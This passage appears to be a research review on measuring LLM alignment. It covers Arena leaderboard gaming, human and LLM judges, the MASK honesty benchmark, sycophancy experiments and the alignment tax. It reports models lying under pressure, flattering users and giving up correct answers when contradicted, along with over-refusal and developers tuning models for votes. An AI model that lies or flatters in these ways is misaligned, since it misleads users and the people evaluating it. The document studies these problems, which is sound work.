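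Safety scores did not follow preference or benchmark scores. StrongREJECT measures how much useful help a model gives with harmful requests, so lower is safer. In the first stage, three of the ten models scored worse than the base model, though the agents' instructions had not mentioned safety. In the second stage, the MiniMax-trained model's score rose from 2.6 to 24.5 and the DeepSeek-trained model's fell from 12.2 to 1.2, though both models gained votes.

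### Training on Arena data

A smaller experiment changed only the training data. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter base model three times, for the same number of steps each time. They took 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples from Arena comparisons and the rest from a mix of instruction-following, multilingual, mathematics and coding data. GPT-4o then compared each version's answers to the 500 Arena-Hard prompts with those of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

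| Share of Arena data | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate on Arena-Hard rose by 112%, while accuracy on MMLU fell slightly. The base model and the amount of training were the same, so the data probably caused the gain. Singh and colleagues conclude that the benefits of Arena data are highly specific and may reflect overfitting.

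The MMLU result is weaker evidence that training on Arena data lowers capability. Accuracy was lowest with 30% Arena data and partly recovered with 70%, but it would be expected to keep falling if Arena data steadily displaced knowledge. Each mix had only one training run, so some of the difference may be chance. MMLU also mostly tests knowledge from pretraining, which brief fine-tuning is unlikely to change much. A test of mathematics or coding would have been more informative, since the Arena data replaced examples of both.

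Some of the gain may come from prompts the model saw in training. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts Arena users sent in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025. A model trained on one month's prompts will have seen some of the next month's, which would help it win Arena votes without making it better at anything else.

LMArena, which runs Arena, disputed the experiment's relevance in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that Arena-Hard is a fixed set of 500 prompts scored by an LLM judge, with no human votes, so a 112% gain there does not show a similar gain on Arena. The original abstract and the later conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* both describe the 112% as a result on Arena-Hard, but Singh and colleagues also wrote, without human votes to support it, that training on Arena data can significantly improve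 a model's ranking.

Singh and colleagues defend using Arena-Hard in place of human votes by citing its 98.6% correlation with Arena's rankings. That correlation shows that Arena-Hard can rank existing models much as voters do, but not that voters will like a model more after training has raised its Arena-Hard score. The LLM judge and the voters might value different features of the new answers. I think the experiment is good evidence that an LLM-judged preference score can rise without an increase in knowledge, but only suggestive evidence that a score based on human votes can.

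### Choosing a model by votes

A developer can also raise its rating without further training by testing several versions privately and releasing the one voters like best. Singh and colleagues identified 27 private models that Meta tested on Arena in the weeks before it released Llama 4.

Part of the benefit is luck. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models, which received ratings of 1,069 and 1,052, each with a margin of error of about 20 points. With margins that large, the best of 27 identical copies would look about 20 points better than it was. Arena's operators replied that this advantage fades as new votes arrive, and put it at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. They also criticized a simulation by Singh and colleagues, which suggested much larger gains, for using an arbitrary spread of ratings.

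Real differences between versions persist. Singh and colleagues also submitted two versions of a larger model, which received ratings of 1,097 and 1,059. Each was slightly better on different benchmarks. A company that chose the higher-rated one would keep whatever part of the lead was real, with no clear gain on benchmarks. LMArena argues that any sizable boost "has to come from substantial model improvements", but this is true only if improvement means winning more votes.

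Both sides have an interest in the dispute. Several of Singh's coauthors disclose that they work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, criticized Arena's first reply for not addressing how companies can test many versions and choose the best. He asked Arena to publish how many versions a company had tested and all their scores.

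### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta's experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick is the best-known case of tuning for votes. *The Llama 4 herd* (Meta, April 2025) advertised Maverick with an Arena rating of 1,417, which came from an "experimental chat version". That version ranked second, while the model Meta released to the public ranked 32nd when Arena added it a few days later.

Two versions of the same model can therefore rank 30 places apart in voter preference. The difference in ratings was less striking than the difference in ranks because many models had similar ratings. The Decoder reports that the experimental version wrote longer answers with more formatting and emoji. Style control lowered it only from second to fifth, so the features Arena adjusts for explain little of the gap between second and 32nd. The rest could come from its tone, which Arena's standard controls don't measure, or from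 answers that were more useful in conversation.

The released version did much better on benchmarks than with voters. It ranked 15th of the 101 models then on Epoch AI's capability index, according to Epoch's *Llama 4 Maverick* page. The comparison is inexact because the index and Arena cover different models, but it suggests the released version was more capable than its votes implied.

The case doesn't show whether tuning for votes reduced Maverick's capability, because the published index scores are for the released version, not the experimental one. Meta did say that balancing reasoning, conversation and different types of input was the most difficult part of Maverick's post-training. Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell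 a researcher like me what to do*, the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Maverick's advertised rating came from the experimental version, so a buyer who combined it with the released version's benchmark scores would not have been describing any model available for download.

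## Can measured alignment be told apart from capability and style?

Retraining can make a model far more popular without making it more capable. Whether the extra popularity counts as better alignment depends on what "alignment" means. The term has at least four meanings, and votes are much better evidence for some than for others.

### Four meanings of alignment

People may call a model aligned because they prefer its answers, or because it follows instructions, is honest, or avoids causing harm. The last three are close to "helpful, honest and harmless", a standard that Anthropic popularized. These four criteria can conflict. If a company tells its chatbot to assure customers that a faulty heater is safe, the chatbot can't both obey and be honest, and customers may well prefer the reassuring answer.

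A vote records preference by definition. It is also reasonable evidence about instruction following, since the voter wrote the prompt and can see whether the response followed it, for example by keeping to three sentences when asked. Honesty is much harder for voters to judge, because they often ask questions they don't know the answer to.

Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, measured how well voters judge answers that can be checked. They selected mathematics prompts with a definite solution from 135,634 Arena votes from April to July 2025. Two language models marked the answers, and the researchers kept the 2,143 pairs of answers on which the models agreed. When only one answer was correct, voters chose it 74% of the time. When both were correct, voters still picked a winner 56% of the time.

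Mathematics is probably one of the easier subjects for voters to judge, since they can work out the problem or may already know the answer. Visitors asked 205 times how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry", presumably knowing the answer already. Voters would probably do worse at judging a claim about tax law. Some of their choices also seem close to arbitrary. Over 1,000 prompts were simple greetings, and voters chose a winner in 79% of those comparisons.

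Votes are the weakest evidence about harm. Most visitors want help with everyday matters (about 30% of the prompts concerned software or AI), so they rarely ask questions that would reveal whether a model will explain how to make a nerve agent.

### Does LLM-judged preference track the other meanings?

In *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), Benjamin Feuer and colleagues tested whether models that score highly with LLM judges also do well on instruction following, honesty and safety. They combined 19 benchmarks with fixed answers, 152,380 test items in all, into separate scores for instruction following, world knowledge and safety. They then compared these with scores on Arena-Hard, mostly for small Llama 3 models with different post-training.

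They concluded that LLM-judged preference does not correlate with any of the three. Part of the evidence comes from models trained first on example answers and then on preferences. The table gives the change in each score during the preference training.

| Data used in the first stage | Arena-Hard | Instruction following | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | +8.1 | +0.7 | +0.4 |
| Magpie | +22.8 | +1.9 | +5.0 |
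| UltraChat | +4.6 | −2.0 | +0.6 |

All three models had higher Arena-Hard win rates afterwards. The changes in instruction following are smaller than the margins of error, and only Magpie's gain in safety is large. World knowledge fell slightly in all three models, which is consistent with an alignment tax. But "does not correlate" is too strong a reading of these figures, because the model with by far the largest gain on Arena-Hard also had the largest gain in safety, and three models are too few to show whether the scores correlate. Win rate and accuracy are also different units, so the larger numbers in the Arena-Hard column don't necessarily mean a larger improvement.

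An editing experiment is more informative about what the judge responds to. Feuer's team altered every answer from their best-scoring model and had GPT-4o-mini judge the results. Changing one important fact in each answer lowered the model's score by 13%. Shortening the answers as much as possible lowered it by 63%, and rewriting them in a sarcastic tone, with instructions to keep the facts unchanged, lowered it by 96%. These edits differ in size, since sarcasm affects a whole answer and the error affects one claim. The judge may also have failed to detect the errors, rather than detecting them and giving them little weight. Either way, the score a developer relies on can fall very little when a model states something false.

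The weakest step in the study is its measure of honesty. Feuer and colleagues count one model as more honest than another if it does better on tests of world knowledge, reasoning that a model can't tell the truth without knowing it. But a model that knows little can still be honest by admitting it, and a knowledgeable one can lie, so their measure can't distinguish honesty from capability.

Later work on LLM judges indicates that the result Chen and colleagues got from surface form on MT-Bench was not unusual. Across five public datasets, judges with no access to the quality being labeled could reproduce 55% to 67% of the labels, so a judge's agreement with such labels is weak evidence that it recognizes that quality. People's votes can miss safety too. When ten agents post-trained the same base model, one model that gained votes became much safer, while another that gained votes became much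 less safe.

### Do raters separate the qualities?

Arena votes may mix alignment, capability and style only because Arena asks a single question. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) asked five questions instead. In their evaluation, HUMAINE, 23,404 paid participants in the United States and Britain compared pairs drawn from 28 models. Each participant picked a topic and sent the same messages to two anonymous models at once for at least three turns. They then chose a model, or a tie, on reasoning and task performance, communication style, how smoothly the conversation went, trust and safety, and the overall result.

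Models' rankings shift considerably between questions. Grok 3 came second on reasoning but eighth on both style and smoothness. Mistral's Magistral Medium came second on smoothness, seventh on reasoning and twelfth on trust. It is less clear which model leads on style, because Petrova and colleagues rank Gemini 2.5 Pro first on every question in one passage and a DeepSeek model first on style in another.

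People called a tie on trust in 65% of comparisons, but on the overall question in only 10%. So in at least 55% of comparisons, they picked an overall winner despite seeing no difference in trust, which means trust can't have decided those votes. The models may have been equally trustworthy, but Petrova and colleagues also suggest that conversations on topics users choose seldom reveal differences in safety. The ties also make the trust ranking less precise. It rests on about 8,400 decisive votes, compared with about 21,600 for the overall ranking, so some of Magistral's drop to twelfth could be chance.

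A pilot study suggests that people may not distinguish all these qualities. Its 514 participants each did six everyday tasks with six different models and rated every conversation on 30 scales, from accuracy to cultural awareness. In the five-factor confirmatory model that Petrova and colleagues had planned, the estimated correlation between task effectiveness and reasoning was 1.006. A real correlation cannot exceed 1, so this estimate means the two factors were not distinguishable in these data. Adaptiveness largely merged with them too. Trust and safety stayed somewhat more distinct but still correlated with general performance.

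The researchers chose the four qualities in the main study partly because the concepts seemed worth keeping separate. Each set of scales was internally consistent (Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of this, was at least 0.89), but it would also be consistent if a single overall impression had determined every rating.

Psychologists call this the halo effect. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) traces the evidence in human raters back to Edward Thorndike in 1920 and has LLM judges consider one criterion at a time to avoid the effect. It is hard to prove because a model that reasons well may actually communicate well too. Some participants in the pilot may also have been generous on every scale and others strict, which would raise the correlations even without a halo effect.

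*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports that the raw scores 12 LLM judges gave essays on different traits correlated at between 0.48 and 0.79. After a statistical model removed the expected scores, the remaining differences had an average correlation of 0.26. By that measure, the judges showed more halo than one group of trained human raters and about as much as another. A different measure reversed the comparison, and no judge showed more halo than the worse of two human raters. So large raw correlations, like those in the pilot, greatly overstate the halo, and it isn't settled whether LLM judges are worse than people. LLM judges can still confuse qualities, as in work on summaries cited by *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text* (2026), where an LLM's scores for one quality matched the reference scores for other qualities better than the reference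 scores for that quality.

In HUMAINE, 65% of the votes on trust were ties, which is evidence against a complete halo effect in people. If one impression determined every rating, participants who preferred a model overall would also have called it more trustworthy, and most did not. People can also agree that an answer has a quality but disagree about its value. In one case from *JudgeProfile* (2026), all seven human raters agreed that one answer had more qualifications and the other was more direct, but they split two to five on which was better. HUMAINE's data are public, so researchers could check how often the trust votes that weren't ties match the overall vote.

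### Lying and being wrong

Honesty is hard to judge even for a careful rater, because the same false sentence can be a lie from one model and a mistake from another. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates the two. It defines a lie as a statement that contradicts the speaker's own belief and that the speaker intends someone to accept. A model is inaccurate if its belief contradicts the facts.

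MASK treats a model's consistent answers to neutral questions as its belief, without assuming that it believes things as people do. Each of about 1,500 examples concerns a checkable proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The test asks the model about it three times in neutral terms and, for yes-or-no propositions, adds two indirect questions. It also puts the model in a situation that rewards a false answer. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six types of pressure, which include standing by an earlier falsehood and inventing statistics. An LLM judge then works out which version of the proposition each answer supports, and a program compares them:

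honesty score = 1 − (lies / examples)

Most early-2025 models lied often. Grok 2 lied in 63% of examples, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%, and no model in the main comparison was openly honest in more than 46%. The remaining examples were evasions or cases where the model had no consistent belief. When the researchers later asked GPT-4o, outside the pressured situation, whether it had lied, its answer matched the benchmark's label 83.6% of the time.

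Across 27 models, training compute had a Spearman correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. Fisher's formula gives a confidence interval of about −0.80 to −0.28 for the honesty correlation. This negative correlation contrasts with the positive correlations between preference scores and capability. Ren and colleagues infer that honesty depends more on developers' fine-tuning choices than on scale.

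The negative sign doesn't show that capability makes models dishonest, because MASK counts a model as lying only when it has a consistent belief, and larger models have consistent beliefs more often. If a small model has a belief in 50% of the examples, a large one has a belief in 90%, and each lies in 40% of those cases, the small model scores 80% for honesty and the large one 64%, although they are equally prone to lie. Better instruction following could also lower the score, because some of the prompts encourage or directly request a false account. A model that carries out such requests more competently will look less honest, so alignment in the sense of following instructions conflicts here with alignment in the sense of honesty.

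Changing one model's behavior avoids having to compare large models with small ones. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave GPT-5.4-mini different system prompts. One told it to put accuracy ahead of agreement while staying respectful, and two others told it to be mildly or strongly sycophantic, that is, to agree with and flatter the user. A baseline version got no such instructions. All four versions took MMLU-Pro, a knowledge and reasoning test, and answered questions from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, while a simulated user kept pushing a different answer.

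| Version | MMLU-Pro accuracy | TruthfulQA accuracy after pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53.0% | 81.9% |
| Baseline | 54.3% | 59.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% |

Accuracy under pressure varied by 73 points, while ordinary accuracy varied by little more than one. The two tests therefore don't measure the same thing, since one kind of truthfulness can change a lot while capability stays almost fixed. The drop in accuracy under pressure is itself unsurprising when a model has been told to agree.

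### Do people prefer flattery?

Naveed and Fain also had 200 people each discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions. Average satisfaction on a five-point scale was 3.76 for the objective version and 4.41 for the baseline. The objective version also scored lower than every other version for respect, and lower than the baseline for trust. In a separate study, 198 people used the same versions to get feedback on emails they had written, and the quality of the final emails did not differ detectably between versions.

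People rated the baseline and both sycophantic versions about equally, even though accuracy under pressure fell from 59.6% to 8.7% across the three. One reason may be that the discussions were about opinions, so users had few chances to see the model abandon a correct answer. The objective version's low ratings are harder to interpret because the prompts changed warmth and tone as well as agreement, so users may have disliked its manner rather than its honesty.

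Other experiments show more clearly that people prefer models that agree with them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a model that either endorsed their actions or did not. Participants rated the endorsing model's answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. They also became more convinced that they had been right. The version published in *Science* in 2026 added a third experiment, bringing the total to 2,405 participants.

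In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging model, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. These people were more likely than those who chose another model to say that their choice had understood them best, but no more likely to say that it had given the most useful advice.

Flattery seems to help only up to a point, though. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) compared answers that ranged from critical to extremely flattering. Quality ratings rose as answers became neutral or supportive, then fell once they became openly sycophantic. In most conditions, people didn't find the most flattering answers the warmest either. People apparently dislike being contradicted more than they enjoy being flattered, which fits Naveed and Fain's result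 that an already agreeable baseline model gained nothing from more flattery.

Votes collected for leaderboards and training show the same preference, but more weakly. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded how strongly answers challenged or endorsed the user's claims. In 12,759 Arena comparisons, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the other 28.4% of the time, less agreeable 19.8% of the time, and equally agreeable the rest of the time. So when two answers differed in agreeableness, the more agreeable one won about 59% of the time.

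Some of the preference for agreement is reasonable, because agreeing with a user who is right is good advice. On Arena, the more agreeable answer led by 14.2 percentage points when the user made a valid factual claim, but by 23.4 points when the user made an invalid claim about morals or personal relationships. In Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries, the more agreeable answer trailed by 2.3 points on the same kind of invalid claim. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that people judge differently when they choose a favorite chatbot than when a study asks them to think about values. If so, how a preference score relates to honesty depends partly on who votes and what they think they are voting for.

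### How refusals fare

Refusing a harmful request is another case where the safer answer could lose a vote, but refusals seem too rare on Arena to affect ratings much. Jung and colleagues examined 1,158 prompts about political and historical disputes, topics that might make models unusually careful, and counted only 22 refusals among 2,316 answers.

If a model wins half of its votes when it answers and loses every time it refuses, refusing 1% of prompts would lower its rating by about 3 points. Refusing 10% would lower it by 35 points, enough to take Arena's leader in November 2026 out of the top fifteen. A developer that wants votes therefore has good reason to eliminate needless refusals, but little to gain or lose from how its model handles rare dangerous requests. A person who sincerely wants help with something harmful will usually prefer the model that provides it, so votes on such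 requests could reward the wrong behavior.

Votes on ordinary prompts also can't show whether people object to the refusal itself or to its wording. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) used a suitable design to study reward models, which score answers during training. Five reward models, and GPT-4o as a judge, scored five ways of responding to the same queries. Having people vote blind on the same responses would show how much a politer or more helpful refusal reduces the loss of votes.

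People can recognize a cautious model when asked about caution directly. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) had 151 people and three LLM judges rate how guarded models' answers were. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.63 across the models, which suggests that models really do differ in caution. Caution differs from safety, because a guarded model may refuse harmless requests and still comply with a cleverly worded dangerous one.

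The 25 models also answered questionnaires about themselves. Their self-described caution correlated at −0.14 with people's ratings of their caution. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, described itself as slightly less guarded than average, while people rated it as much more guarded. Self-described caution was also almost unrelated to a broad "good assistant" factor, but this would be good evidence of discriminant validity only if the self-descriptions were accurate. As Contreras concludes, claims about a model's caution should rest on its behavior.

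### Two positions on what the scores contain

Skeptics can argue that today's alignment scores measure little beyond capability and a pleasant style. In the safetywashing study, preference scores rose with capability. In the editing experiment, an LLM judge lowered scores far more for a bad tone than for a false claim. Participants in HUMAINE's pilot hardly distinguished reasoning from general usefulness.

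The opposing view is that alignment is real but these instruments miss it. Supporters can point out that voters never see a model under pressure to lie, and that tests which do apply pressure give quite different results. Some would add that good training should make alignment rise with capability, because a more capable model can interpret instructions better and is more likely to detect gaps in its own knowledge. A strong correlation with capability would then be a sign that training had worked, and wouldn't prove that the score is redundant.

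| Test | If scores contain only capability and manner | If alignment is a separate quality |
|---|---|---|
| Compare two honesty tests in different formats, with capability and style held fixed | Little correlation remains | A clear correlation remains |
| Enlarge a model without changing its post-training | Alignment scores rise | They need not rise |
| Train a model to be honest, with capability and tone held fixed | Alignment scores barely change | Honesty rises, though votes may not |

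The partial correlation formula shows how the first test would work. Suppose two honesty benchmarks each correlate at 0.7 with capability. If they correlate with each other at 0.5, capability explains nearly all of that correlation, and the partial correlation is 0.02. If they correlate with each other at 0.7, the partial correlation is 0.41, so they share something besides capability. A result near zero would still be ambiguous, because adjusting for capability could also remove honesty that good training had raised along with it, a problem the other two tests avoid.

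Naveed and Fain's experiment comes closest to the last test, and it favors the view that honesty is separate, although they used instructions instead of training and didn't hold tone fixed. It gives less support to the idea that alignment is a single quality. The strongly sycophantic version gave up correct answers most readily, but the baseline was the most likely to praise a piece of work more after the user said they liked it. The mildly and strongly sycophantic versions both affirmed users 94% of the time, but the strong one sided with both parties to the same quarrel in 63% of cases, compared with 41% for the mild one. If even sycophancy has several parts, it is less surprising that safety benchmarks with the same label often disagree. The claim that honesty under pressure can be measured is therefore easier to defend than the claim that alignment can.

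There is very little evidence on whether good training makes honesty rise with capability. If it does, larger models should benefit more from the same treatment. Ren and colleagues tried two treatments on Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. An instruction to be honest raised the honesty score by 12.2% for the smaller model and 8.8% for the larger one. Adjusting the models' internal representations raised it by 6.6% and 13.1%. The larger model benefited more from only the second treatment, and a useful answer would need tests on many more sizes and much newer models.

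## Is the alignment tax real or an artifact of measurement?

A developer that trains a model to be honest or to refuse dangerous requests needs to know whether the training made it worse at mathematics, coding or anything else. Correlations across existing models can't settle this, so researchers usually test one model before and after the training. In some of these experiments the model lost half its reasoning accuracy, and in others it lost nothing. The training methods varied widely, but so did the scoring and the choice of comparison, either of which can make a model appear to lose ability when it hasn't.

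### The first reports

Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic made an early measurement of the alignment tax in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). They steered models with a prompt containing examples of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, and then trained models to behave the same way without the prompt. Small models did somewhat worse on some capability tests, but large ones lost almost nothing.

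OpenAI found a clearer loss in 2022, when Long Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on human preferences to produce InstructGPT. People preferred the new model's answers, but its scores fell on tests of reading comprehension, commonsense sentence completion and translation from French. The team then mixed ordinary pretraining text into the preference training, so the model kept training on next-word prediction as well. This reduced the losses on every test and eliminated the one in sentence completion, but the model still trailed GPT-3 in reading comprehension and translation.

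The same year, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic compared models of different sizes, up to 52 billion parameters. Preference training lowered the small models' scores on many tests. It raised the scores of the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters when the prompt had no worked examples, and left them about the same when it did. The tax seemed to be mainly a problem for small models.

### Compared with what?

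The common definition, which *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) uses, is a simple subtraction:

tax = score before alignment − score after alignment

This attributes every effect of the extra training to alignment. A fairer comparison uses a second copy of the starting model, which gets the same amount of computing power for ordinary training:

tax = comparison model's score − aligned model's score

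Suppose a model scores 60 before safety training and 62 after it, while the comparison model reaches 66. Under the first definition, the model gains 2 points, although the developer gave up 4. The first definition can also overstate the tax. If the aligned model falls to 50 and the comparison model to 51, 9 of the 10 points lost come from further training of any kind, and only 1 from alignment.

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu et al., 2026) uses both comparisons. For a single training step, it compares an update on safety and reasoning with an update on reasoning alone. For the whole process, it compares the final model with the original and counts any gain as a tax of zero. This biases the average tax upward, because chance gains no longer offset chance losses. If safety training has no effect and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 2 points, the average tax will be about 0.8 points.

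The size of an alignment tax also depends on how much safer the model becomes. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) therefore defines the tax as the capability lost in bringing a model to a fixed safety target. Without such a target, a method can seem to have a small tax because it barely improved safety.

### What preference tuning costs an 8-billion-parameter model

In *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026) tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 44,000 pairs of answers that people had compared for helpfulness. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. They also trained versions on a random 5% of the pairs and on a 5% selected to limit the alignment tax.

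| Test | Before | All pairs | Random 5% | Selected 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68.8 | 66.2 | 68.2 | 68.5 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 80.6 | 70.7 | 80.2 | 78.5 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 83.6 | 81.6 | 83.1 | 82.9 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 66.5 | 62.8 | 59.1 | 64.6 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 84.9 | 76.3 | 83.2 | 85.6 |
| Average of the five | 76.9 | 71.5 | 74.8 | 76.0 |
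| Agreement with human choices | 61.6 | 65.4 | 64.8 | 66.3 |

Training on all the pairs lowered scores by 5.4 points on average. Scores fell by about 9 or 10 points each in instruction following and mathematics, and by 2 or 3 on the two tests closest to factual knowledge. A second model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, lost only 2.3 points with the same data.

Training on the random 5% of pairs lowered the score by 2.1 points, and programming accounts for 70% of that drop. The model solved 12 fewer of HumanEval's 164 programming problems than before. The version trained on all the pairs solved only 6 fewer than before, despite 20 times as much training, so some of the loss from the 5% subset is probably chance. The subset still produced most of the gain in agreement, where agreement is the share of test pairs in which the model assigns the preferred answer a higher probability. Nobody judged the answers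 that the tuned models would write.

The model trained on 5% of the data also had about a twentieth of the training steps, so its smaller loss in capability could simply reflect less training. Kim and colleagues avoided this problem in another experiment. They divided the pairs into five equal groups by how different the two answers' probabilities were under the original model, and trained a separate model on each group. Training on the pairs with the closest probabilities lowered capability by 0.08 points and raised agreement by 3.3. Training on the pairs with the most different probabilities lowered capability by 3.48 points and raised agreement by only 1.8. These models had the same amount of preference training, so the loss in capability depended heavily on which preferences they learned.

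### A comparison with equal compute

*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) compared two models that started from the same point and received equal compute. Both were trained with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce the kinds of answers that earn a high reward. One model trained only on OpenAI's standard tasks. For the other, the researchers replaced 5% of the data with conversations in which the model was rewarded for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction.

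The second model did better on 44 of 53 independent tests of alignment and benefit to users, and it didn't do worse on any of the four capability tests.

| Test | Standard training | With 5% trait training | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 71.5 | 76.2 | +4.7 (2.2 to 7.1) |
| HMMT (competition mathematics) | 66.2 | 71.0 | +4.8 (−1.1 to 10.7) |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 23.4 | 30.5 | +7.1 (4.8 to 9.4) |
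| Instruction following | 16.4 | 17.6 | +1.2 (−3.5 to 5.9) |

The results make a large tax unlikely. Even for instruction following, which has the least favorable estimate, the interval excludes a loss of more than 3.5 points. But the results don't establish that training for honesty improves science and coding, because the intervals appear to cover only variation between test answers, and two runs of the same training recipe can also end up with different abilities.

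The other 95% of the training was ordinary, so the model kept training on its existing skills, much as InstructGPT did once OpenAI added pretraining text. We can't infer from this result how much capability a model would lose if safety training were a separate round after capability training had ended.

### The "safety tax" on reasoning models

A separate round of this kind produced the largest losses. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tuned all the weights of s1.1-32B, an open model trained to reason at length, on 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. One version of the training data had the same short reasoning before every refusal, while the other had long reasoning.

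With short refusals, s1.1-32B's average accuracy in mathematics and science fell from 63.4% to 32.5%, below the 40.8% of the ordinary model it was built on. With long reasoning, accuracy fell only to 56.3%. But harmful answers fell from 60.4% to 0.8% with short refusals and only to 30.8% with long reasoning, so the two accuracy losses came with different levels of safety.

Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off between safety and reasoning seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training, but they compared each tuned model only with the original. A model tuned on 1,000 harmless questions with equally short reasoning might have lost just as much accuracy, in which case the short examples would have caused the loss rather than learning to refuse.

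A follow-up, *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the way the examples are written matters a great deal. Training a 7-billion-parameter version of s1.1 on short refusals lowered its average accuracy from 57.8% to 18.5%. When the model first rewrote the same examples in its own words, accuracy fell only to 48.7%. The number of examples and rounds of training stayed the same, so about three quarters of the original loss came from the wording. The average safety score was slightly lower with the rewritten examples, at 96.3% instead of 99.5%.

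Xie and colleagues argue that training on text unlike a model's own writing disrupts the model more. One of Huang and colleagues' results fits this. Training on long-reasoning examples from a DeepSeek model lowered another DeepSeek model's GPQA score by 1 point and s1.1-32B's by 7. But the DeepSeek model ended up less safe than s1.1-32B, so its score may have fallen less because it learned less from the examples. Rewriting may also have helped simply by bringing back longer reasoning.

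### How measurement can create a tax

A scorer may mark a correct answer wrong. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, tuned a 4-billion-parameter model eight times on preferences about company filings. In one test, the model had to extract a company, a section and a date from a passage. Partway through training, it scored 61.6% when an exact match was required. Many of the answers marked wrong were ones like "1" where the answer key had "Item 1", and when Yuan accepted these, the score was 98.8%. Researchers can check for this problem by rescoring the same answers with a more tolerant rule, chosen in advance, and counting format errors separately. Format failures also distorted some of the benchmark scores in the RSI Arena experiment.

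The same check can confirm that a loss is real. In another of Yuan's tests, the model had to sort questions into five categories, and its accuracy fell from 93.8% to 63.6%. By the end, 10.6% of its outputs weren't valid category names, but another 25.8% were valid names for the wrong category, which would count as errors even under tolerant scoring.

The prompt format can favor either the base model or the assistant trained from it. Many benchmarks present a passage for the model to continue, often after a few solved examples, which suits a base model better than an assistant trained to answer user messages in a chat format. A test without examples can instead make alignment training look like a gain in ability, because a base model may not respond to a bare question with an answer. This may explain part of Bai and colleagues' result, since their larger models improved only when the prompt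 had no examples. An investigator can check for either bias by running both models in both formats and seeing whether the gap remains.

Refusals can look like ignorance. If a model refuses a share f of the questions and gets a share a of all the questions right, its accuracy on those it answers is

a / (1 − f)

A model that scores 57% and refuses 5% of the questions is right on 60% of those it answers. If it also scored 60% before safety training, when it refused nothing, refusals could explain the whole loss. The investigator should report the refusal rate and compare the models on questions that both answered. Jagadeesh and colleagues did this for their alignment tests, where the trait-trained model refused 23.9% of prompts and the comparison model 13.2%. On prompts that both answered, the trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests. On capability tests, however, if a model refuses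 mostly hard questions, its score on the rest will overstate its ability.

Safety training can also shorten a model's reasoning without removing any knowledge. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) suggests how much length matters. The researchers trained a small reasoning model to imitate a blend of its own predictions and those of a version with more mathematics training. Giving that version more weight in the blend produced shorter reasoning.

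| Version | Tokens per AIME 2024 problem | AIME 2024 accuracy | MATH-500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12,602 | 30.0% | 80.2% |
| Moderate blend | 8,091 | 41.3% | 85.2% |
| Strong blend | 6,004 | 29.6% | 81.6% |
| Repeated blending | 4,294 | 14.6% | 75.9% |

The model could cut its reasoning in half without losing accuracy, helped by what it learned from the better-trained version. Cutting it by two thirds halved its accuracy on AIME but lowered its accuracy on the easier MATH-500 by only 4 points. An investigator can detect this effect by recording the length of the reasoning and comparing the models at equal lengths. If a prompt or setting that lengthens the reasoning restores the score, the model hasn't lost the ability.

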